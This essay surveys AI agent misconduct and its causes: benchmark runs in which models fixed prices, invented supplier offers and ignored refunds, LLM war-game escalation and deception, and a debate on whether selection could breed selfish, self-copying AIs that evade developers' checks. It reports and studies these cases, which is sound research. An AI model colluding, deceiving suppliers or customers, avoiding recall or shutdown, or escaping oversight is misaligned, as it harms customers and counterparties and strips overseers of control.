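Another developer's model had already suggested that an AI could win without misconduct. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relied on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was not neutral, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

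Those invitations came from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. It competed against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in five Arena runs and started every cartel, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations. Fable 5 also told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. It once rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

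Despite this behavior, Fable 5 finished last in the Arena and earned less than Opus 4.7 in the single-agent test at every level of effort. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally prone to forming cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

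The next Arena round, in July, was between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew they were writing to other AIs but saw only human names, so they couldn't tell which model was which. They could complain to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and no one intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel, according to Inc. Russia, asking the others not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale for less than $2.15 a bottle. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. Sol then reported Opus 5 to management for breaking the agreement and asked for a fine or disqualification.

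Over the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every run. Its other conduct was clearly bad. It invented competing offers to push suppliers' prices down. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

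Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 set its record balance of $11,182 in the single-agent test, where it had no rivals to collude with, although several press reports attributed the record to this conduct. In the Arena, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The single-agent record was only $245 above Opus 4.7's balance, a small lead given the $2,094 uncertainty listed for Opus 5's average.

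Sol won while treating customers much better. It paid $655 in refunds over the six runs, while Opus 5 paid $8.54, a difference of about $108 a run. Opus 5 would still have been behind if it had paid no refunds and Sol had paid the same amount. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails saved money because there was no clear penalty, though customers of a real shop might have imposed one.

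TechFeed noted that Anthropic had announced Opus 5 a few days earlier as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be correct. A broad audit covers many situations in which the model would gain nothing by lying, so a low average rate of deception is weak evidence of how it behaves when lying earns money.

In the newest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), none of the three new models fixed prices, but all of them deceived their suppliers.

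| Model | Average single-agent balance | Treatment of suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival offers | In all six runs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories | None |

GPT-6 Sol also won three of the four Arena games without a cartel, so a model can be good at business without fixing prices. It is less clear whether a model can reach the top of this leaderboard without deceiving anybody. Comparing different models can't settle this, because a more capable model may earn more in spite of its lies. Measuring how much dishonesty adds to earnings would require changing one model's honesty and keeping everything else the same.

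Many of the models also knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. At the 2026 AI Engineer conference, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs acknowledged that such a test might show how an agent would treat real customers, or only how it behaves when it believes nobody can suffer. Andon Labs has since given agents a real shop and a café to run. Knowing about the simulation can't be the whole explanation, since Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in a simulated test even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act can be detected than on how much harm it does, which is what training would produce if misconduct was penalized but only caught some of the time.

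### When profit-seekers cooperate against customers

A cartel is a form of cooperation, but each member has a reason to cheat. At Sol's agreed price of $2.15, each bottle sold for 65 cents more than its wholesale price. If 30 customers a day divided equally among the three machines, each machine would make $6.50 a day. A machine that dropped its price to $2.14 would get all 30 customers and make $19.20 a day until the others reacted.

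Repetition can hold a cartel together in the same way that it holds the prisoner's dilemma together. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of 1 each day, and each day counts δ times as much as the day before. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/*n* every day, or (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth almost 1 on the first day, and nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost for ever. The agreement is therefore worth keeping when

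δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers need a δ of at least 2/3, and eight need at least 7/8. A larger cartel is harder to sustain, but sellers who can change prices every day and expect to stay in business for years easily meet either condition.

Anthropic put between three and eight of its agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition. All the agents had the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

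With every direct means of communication removed, the agents still watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also end up with identical prices if they competed fiercely. The margin above cost would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure for the games without a private channel. It does describe the behaviour as collusion and connects it with how alike the agents are. An agent that expects the others to reason as it does can guess that if it holds a high price, they will too.

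Economists had seen much simpler programs do this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms began with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and were each rewarded only for their own profit. After hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, they had usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms had learned to punish a price cut and then restore the high price without being programmed to do either.

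*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, a 2024 paper by Fershtman, John Asker and Ariel Pakes, later showed that this depends heavily on design. It compared algorithms that learn only from the price they charged with algorithms that also work out what other prices would have earned. When neither kind gave any weight to future profits, the first could end up close to the monopoly price, while the second learned to compete. Both kinds had the goal of making money, so that goal did not determine whether they competed or kept prices high.

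Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence from real markets in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs learned not to undercut each other, though the researchers could observe only the prices, not how the software set them.

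Language models don't need the long period of trial and error, because the text they are trained on already describes price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, from 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. A business could therefore end up with a colluding agent because it worded the instructions carelessly, and more careful wording could prevent some of the harm.

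The law deals much better with the agents that wrote to each other than with those that only watched the board. The Sherman Act forbids written agreements on minimum prices, and replacing the human negotiators with software doesn't make such agreements legal. Separate sellers who only observe and match a high price have generally broken no law in the United States. Regulators have had more success where rivals use the same software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents, alleging that landlords were sharing private data through it instead of competing. The following year, the company agreed in a proposed settlement to limit its use of such data. That remedy wouldn't affect Anthropic's agents on the public board, which shared no private data and needed only to see one another's prices.

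## Whether military AI needs aggressive motives

Unlike a shop, which can do well with an agent that bargains gently, an army sometimes buys a machine to destroy things. Any weapon that picks its own targets is aggressive in the broad sense of being ready to harm others to get a result. It is a separate question whether the weapon needs an aggressive motive, meaning a preference for attack or dominance over other ways of carrying out its orders.

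### Harm without a preference for attack

A missile-defence system can do a lot of harm without an aggressive motive. Its computer tracks an incoming object by radar, works out where it will land and launches an interceptor if the object threatens the defended area. Israel's Iron Dome does not intercept rockets heading for open ground. A system that wanted to destroy as many rockets as possible would be worse at the job, because it would run out of interceptors sooner.

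Such a system can still kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Even a system whose only goal was to save lives could shoot down a friendly aircraft. Suppose a missile would kill 50 people, an aircraft carries a crew of two, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an object is a missile. Letting it through would lead to 2.5 deaths on average and shooting it down to 1.9, so the system would fire even though the object was 95 per cent likely to be an aircraft.

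An autonomous drone can also be ordered to do harm. Suppose a commander tells one to destroy any enemy tank that crosses a bridge before noon. The drone circles, compares what it sees with stored images of tanks, and dives on the first one to cross. It needs to recognise tanks and fly accurately, but it does not need to like destroying them. A preference for attacking would show only when the order gave no reason to attack. For instance, if the tank turned back or the commander recalled the drone, a drone without the preference would return to base.

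Training could accidentally make one drone prefer destroying tanks to making them retreat, while another with the same warhead and orders had no such preference. If a drone earned a point for every tank that failed to cross, it would gain as much from a retreat as from a destroyed tank. A drone that earned points only for destroyed tanks would gain nothing from a retreat, so it would do better to strike before the tank could turn round.

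### How an arms race could produce aggressive weapons

Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that arms races would put growing pressure on armies to give robotic weapons autonomy, and that this pressure would be hard to curb. Recent American policy fits his prediction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by October 2027.

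Competition over speed can make autonomous weapons quicker to attack, even if they have no aggressive motive. When two armed drones approach each other, each may calculate a rising probability that the other is hostile. If one fires at 90 per cent and the other at 60 per cent, the second will usually shoot first. An army that loses enough drones this way has a reason to lower its own threshold, which gives its rival a reason to go lower still. Both could end up with weapons that attack on weak evidence, although neither army wanted this, and the weapons' lack of aggressive motives would do little to protect people mistaken for enemies.

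Training that rewards victory adds to the danger. In a 2020 contest of simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The program relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which human pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. The simulation rewarded hits, and the program had no life to lose. A designer could have subtracted points for dangerous passes, but a more cautious program might then have lost.

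Armies can also favour aggression when they choose among finished weapons. The officials setting up the new command plan to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If they measure performance mainly by targets destroyed, they will favour weapons that attack readily, but they could favour restraint if they also count strikes on the wrong target and failures to stop when ordered.

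Beliefs about a rival may be enough to keep the race going. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the United States cannot stay cautious indefinitely because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Yet the same paper states that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U.

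### Why commanders need weapons that can stop

Armies fight for political ends, which can change within hours. A government may agree to a ceasefire, discover a target is a hospital, or decide it has made its point. A weapon that wanted victory for its own sake would be a liability in these cases. Suppose a drone has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it goes home. A recall order would reduce its expected score from 0.8 to 0, so the drone has a reason to avoid receiving the order. If it instead scores 1 for doing whatever its commander currently wants, it loses nothing by turning back.

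Restraint also makes threats more effective. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that when one side threatens to attack unless its enemy stops, the threat works only if the enemy believes that stopping will prevent the attack. An enemy facing a weapon that will attack anyway has no reason to comply. Commanders also need to predict what their weapons will do because hundreds of drones may be flying near friendly aircraft and troops.

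These are good reasons for an army not to want aggressive motives, but they don't ensure that it gets the obedience it wants. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems depend on a radio link to an operator and become useless when an enemy jams it. Autonomy is attractive because it would let a drone carry on without the link, but the drone then couldn't receive a recall order. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should continue its attack or abandon it. Always abandoning the attack would encourage enemies to jam every drone, but if drones always continued, the army couldn't call off an attack after losing contact. A time limit is a compromise that restricts how long an unreachable drone can keep attacking.

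### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces use language models mainly for analysis, planning and advice. If these models tended to recommend attacking, their advice could push human leaders towards war even if the models controlled no weapons. Researchers have therefore tested them in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) was an early study, and all the models it tested are now obsolete. In each simulation, one model ran eight fictional countries, choosing their military and diplomatic actions over a series of simulated days. Several of the models tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. A version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual post-training was especially erratic and violent, which suggests that post-training can restrain a model as well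 as make it more competitive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then secretly chose their real one, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game.

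In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. Some of these games may not have included an actual strike, because the scale places threats against cities above that level. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when losing. The models also deceived one another. Claude's actions closely matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of the scale, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

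All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a series of strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An agent can therefore cause a catastrophe it was trying to avoid if it is willing to come close to one.

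### The model, the scenario or the objective

The objective explains part of this behaviour. Under Payne's scoring, a concession usually gave territory to the other side, and the victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. Payne found the absence of concessions puzzling and suggested that training might make models unable to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options without their numerical values, but they could see territory change hands after every turn. A player trying to win such a game has little reason to concede, whether or not it is aggressive.

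The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both leaders read that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Deadlines also seem to have mattered. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. If the side behind on the last turn is certain to lose, even a reckless gamble improves its chances. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

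The models also made a difference. In one scenario, where a leader who backed down risked losing allies, each pairing played under the same scoring and briefing.

| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 |

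Each row is a single game, so chance could account for some of the difference. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without a nuclear strike under rules that rewarded escalation, so the rules didn't make a strike inevitable. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned this restraint from training on human ratings and that deadlines could override it, but he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

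Other studies have changed the wording more deliberately. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models simulate a dispute over Greenland. Every model escalated more when the text primed it to think about coercion, and escalation fell strongly when the text stressed norms. The study's measure of escalation includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean violence. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the war game from an earlier study and substantially reduced escalation with two simple changes that required no retraining.

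Wording can also determine whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons. All nine models tested would decide whether to launch when the choice was presented as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins. A model that launches may be aggressive, or it may have understood the rules of what it took to be a harmless game.

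These results are some evidence that a model will escalate if its instructions and scoring favour escalation, and that some models escalate more readily than others. They are poor evidence that language models want to dominate. A cleaner test would keep Payne's models and briefings but subtract points for deaths, or let both sides gain from a settlement. If a model still escalated as often, its own dispositions would be a more likely cause. For a government relying on a model's advice, however, escalation caused by a badly worded briefing could be just as dangerous.

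### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive has several requirements:

- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
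- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers, in a section of US law reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The directive doesn't mention aggressive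 motives, but it works against them because a weapon with a strong preference for attack would have trouble staying within its commander's intentions, as the directive requires.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, CSIS reports. The memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor what AI systems do and correct them. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy.

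Written policy is also weaker evidence than practice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too small a sample to represent the rest.

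International law already requires some restraint from any attacker. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. An army that follows this rule needs either some way to stop a weapon after launch or a weapon that can itself recognise that the target is not military. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want rules specifically for autonomous weapons, or a ban on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

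### What AI developers allowed in 2026

Companies that supply language models can set their own limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence. His objection concerned mistakes by the models, not aggressive motives. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

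OpenAI agreed to permit all lawful uses. Its contract forbids the Pentagon from letting the company's models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This excludes less than Anthropic's refusal did, because Directive 3000.09 leaves room for weapons that attack without a person approving each strike. OpenAI also insisted on running its models only on cloud servers, and argued that this would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons because those need software on board. A model on a distant server could not control a drone that had lost its radio link, but the restriction alone would not stop the model from choosing targets for drones that were still connected. CSIS wants the Pentagon to start treating that kind of software as a weapon in its own right.

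## Whether selfishness depends on evolution by natural selection

Biologists explain the human drives for survival, resources and status by natural selection. Ancestors who avoided death, held on to food and gained rank tended to leave more descendants, who inherited the same tendencies. Several writers infer that machines, which have no such ancestry, will lack these drives unless somebody builds them in. Builders may have little reason to do so, since a commander has no use for a drone that fears for its own survival and a shopkeeper has no use for a pricing agent that craves status.

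### Intelligence without instincts

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued it again in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). The argument has three steps:

1. Natural selection gave people drives for survival and dominance because those drives helped our ancestors to reproduce.
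2. Intelligence is an ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
3. Engineers can therefore build a very intelligent machine that has neither drive.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is consistent with the second step, because it does not specify what an agent wants. Zador and LeCun also argue that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence, according to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, which summarises their essay.

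The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), gives chess programs as another example. Developers have improved them for decades and they now easily beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about an agent that can run commands on a company's servers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

The usual reply is that an agent has to keep running to achieve almost any goal, so self-preservation can arise as a means without evolution. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A machine without a survival instinct might therefore still resist shutdown. But this doesn't refute the three steps, because it gives no reason to expect a machine to want survival or high rank as a final goal. Suppose someone wants to switch off a coffee-fetching robot and send an equally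 good one in its place. The robot has a reason to object if it wants to survive for its own sake, but not if it only wants the coffee to arrive.

Another weakness is the assumption that a machine has a drive only if an engineer puts it there. Natural selection produced drives in animals without an engineer, so it might do the same in AI systems if they began to evolve.

### The conditions for selection

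Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will make AI agents selfish. He uses "selfish" in a biological sense, for behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others and whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A lion with a gene for sparing all cubs would have fewer cubs of its own. By this definition, a nursing AI that spreads through hospitals by replacing nurses could be selfish even if it cared only about patients. Selection for this kind of selfishness could therefore produce agents whose goals still give weight to others.

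Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, one of which is variation. Companies train different models, and users give the same model different instructions, tools and limits. Hendrycks imagines a careless company that replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Copies of a single model start out identical, so most of the variation among them comes from what users tell them and connect them to.

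Natural selection also requires later individuals to resemble earlier ones, which Hendrycks calls retention. Developers reuse the code, data and training methods of old models, and users copy instructions that worked. But a particular trait may not last, as when Opus 4.8 lost much of Opus 4.7's dishonesty. Boudry and Friederich (2025) add in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies borrow one another's methods and sometimes redesign systems from scratch. This mixes the lines of descent and makes it harder for small inherited changes to build up. Hendrycks, however, argues that selection requires only some similarity between one version and the next.

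Finally, variants must spread at different rates. They do, since customers run many copies of some models and developers retire others. An agent might spread because it is useful or because it convinces its owner that it is. It might also last because it is hard to remove. If a firm can uninstall one accounting agent in an afternoon but would have to rebuild its payroll system to remove another, it will probably keep the second longer, even if both do the same work.

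AI systems therefore meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. An agent willing to break the law when nobody is looking has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus others. Among animals, altruism can survive when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs far more capable than they are. He also thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, so a population might change very quickly.

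### What a 10 per cent advantage does

Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's deployed agents belong to a self-serving variant, and that in every round people make 10 per cent more copies of it than of the ordinary agents. The ratio of self-serving to ordinary agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After *n* rounds it is

1.1ⁿ / 99

The variant makes up more than half of the population once this ratio exceeds 1, which first happens after 49 rounds. If a round lasts a week, that takes less than a year.

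If developers also discard 10 per cent of the variant's copies each round, its relative growth becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the variant slowly declines. The table shows how much the discard rate affects this result.

| Share of the variant's copies discarded each round | Relative growth per round | Variant's share after 49 rounds | Rounds until it passes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 52% | 49 |
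| 5% | 1.045 | 8% | 105 |
| One in 11 | 1.00 | 1% | Never |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.6% | Never |

Developers can stop self-serving agents from spreading by catching slightly more than one in 11 of them each round. But they must be able to tell these agents from ordinary ones. If they catch 10 per cent of the self-serving agents and discard 10 per cent of the ordinary ones by mistake, the self-serving variant again grows by a factor of 1.1 relative to the ordinary one.

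The developers' checks must also keep catching self-serving behaviour. Suppose a few self-serving agents happen to behave in a way that the checks miss half the time. These agents lose only 5 per cent of their copies each round, so they spread while those that are easier to catch decline. The checks end up favouring agents that are hard to catch, even if no agent knows that anyone is checking.

### Breeders and the traits they can see

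Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfish AI likely. Nobody decides which wild animals reproduce, but breeders decide which domesticated ones do, and they can choose traits that would be useless or harmful to an animal living on its own. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The developers in the example select agents in the same way when they discard self-serving ones.

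Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that AI will evolve, and these cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But his prediction that evolved AI will be selfish relies on what happens when nobody directs the selection. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is a fair defence of his claim that selection will occur, but it doesn't support his prediction about which traits will result.

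Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the drones that kill most effectively. Boudry and Friederich would still call such drones domesticated because people control which designs the army copies.

Hendrycks could reply that companies under competitive pressure will choose agents they would rather not have. He points out that developers have already given up some control to get better performance. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, but today's models learn from data in ways their developers only partly understand.

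Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and regulators investigate crashes. Security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also note that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, so a breeder doesn't need to know how a trait works to select it.

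These examples support Boudry and Friederich's case only for traits that somebody notices. A plane crash is much harder to hide than an agent's lie to a supplier. Early farmers changed their animals by keeping the best ones, without planning a new breed. A shop that chooses agents by profit could likewise breed dishonest ones without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous plants. Human control over copying prevents selfishness only if the people in control can detect it and care enough to reject it.

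An agent might also hide its selfishness from its developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish agent would have a reason to do this, so hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good answer to the idea that an unselfish agent would start scheming to escape selection, but it doesn't cover agents that escape detection by chance, as in the copying example. For those, Boudry and Friederich have to rely on developers noticing the growing problem and changing their checks.

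### How AI could go feral

An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates again. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. It discusses several developments that could move AI towards the ecosystem scenario.

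The most direct way for natural selection to act on AI systems is for them to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. If the copies differed and competed for computing time or money, those best at getting copied and avoiding deletion would spread, whatever people thought of them. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The reply acknowledges that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone would not lead to selection either, because selection requires differences among the copies.

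Control could also become divided. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify the model. Some people may then select for models that write catchy posts, evade filters or hack well. Boudry compares these people to the many farmers who bred medieval crops, and argues that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single selfish type. He is right that their choices are not blind, but one careless user who lets agents copy themselves unsupervised could start a feral population, even if everyone else is responsible.

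Müller and colleagues see another difference between AI development and farming. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape control. Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't make a system want to escape. Both claims can be true, since greater intelligence would make an escape more damaging if something else, such as a badly chosen reward, gave an agent a reason to attempt one.

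AI systems might also design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes an intermediate stage, in which programs determine how their descendants differ from them while people still decide which lineages get computing resources. If AI systems took over that decision too, Boudry and Friederich would not expect blind selection, because an intelligent system could plan its own development. People would still have reason to worry, because the AI would replace them as the breeder and choose traits that served its own goals.

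Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. Part of his evidence is that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues warn that every imperfect attempt to destroy feral systems would favour the ones best at surviving it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees. He concedes that prehistoric people drove several large animals to extinction, but considers that case different because those animals had no comparably intelligent defenders. His forecast therefore depends on the obedient AIs being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

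Unlike a wild population, a feral one would start with whatever dispositions its developers had trained into it, and a rare self-serving variant would need time to spread. With the 10 per cent advantage in the example, that would take 49 rounds of copying, which could last hours or years depending on how fast the agents copied themselves.

Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Nobody can now provide such control for models whose weights are already public. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask only for a measurable test of when a system has become capable enough of evolving to need such controls.

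### Two meanings of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry restates his case by distinguishing the goals of evolved creatures from those of programs. He describes an animal's goals as lasting drives tied to a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, and a program's goal as a narrow target that depends on the situation. He argues that current AI systems have only such targets, and that a language model with no task will do nothing until it is given one.

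He applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns may avoid being eaten and leave more offspring, so the deception benefits its genes. He argues that a deployed language model doesn't get copied more by fooling someone, so it only appears to deceive.

This claim is too strong for agents that businesses choose by profit, because an agent that lies profitably can be copied more. Boudry argues more convincingly that developers respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it, which would make deception a disadvantage. Opus 4.8 fits this account, but the later Claude Fable 5 fits it less well because it again lied to a supplier.

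An agent also doesn't need animal-like drives to cause harm. The three migrating agents sabotaged one another over a narrow target that lasted four hours. Boudry's distinction is a good reason to doubt that such agents want to survive or dominate for their own sake, but it gives little reason to think they won't harm their rivals.

### Evidence from populations of agents

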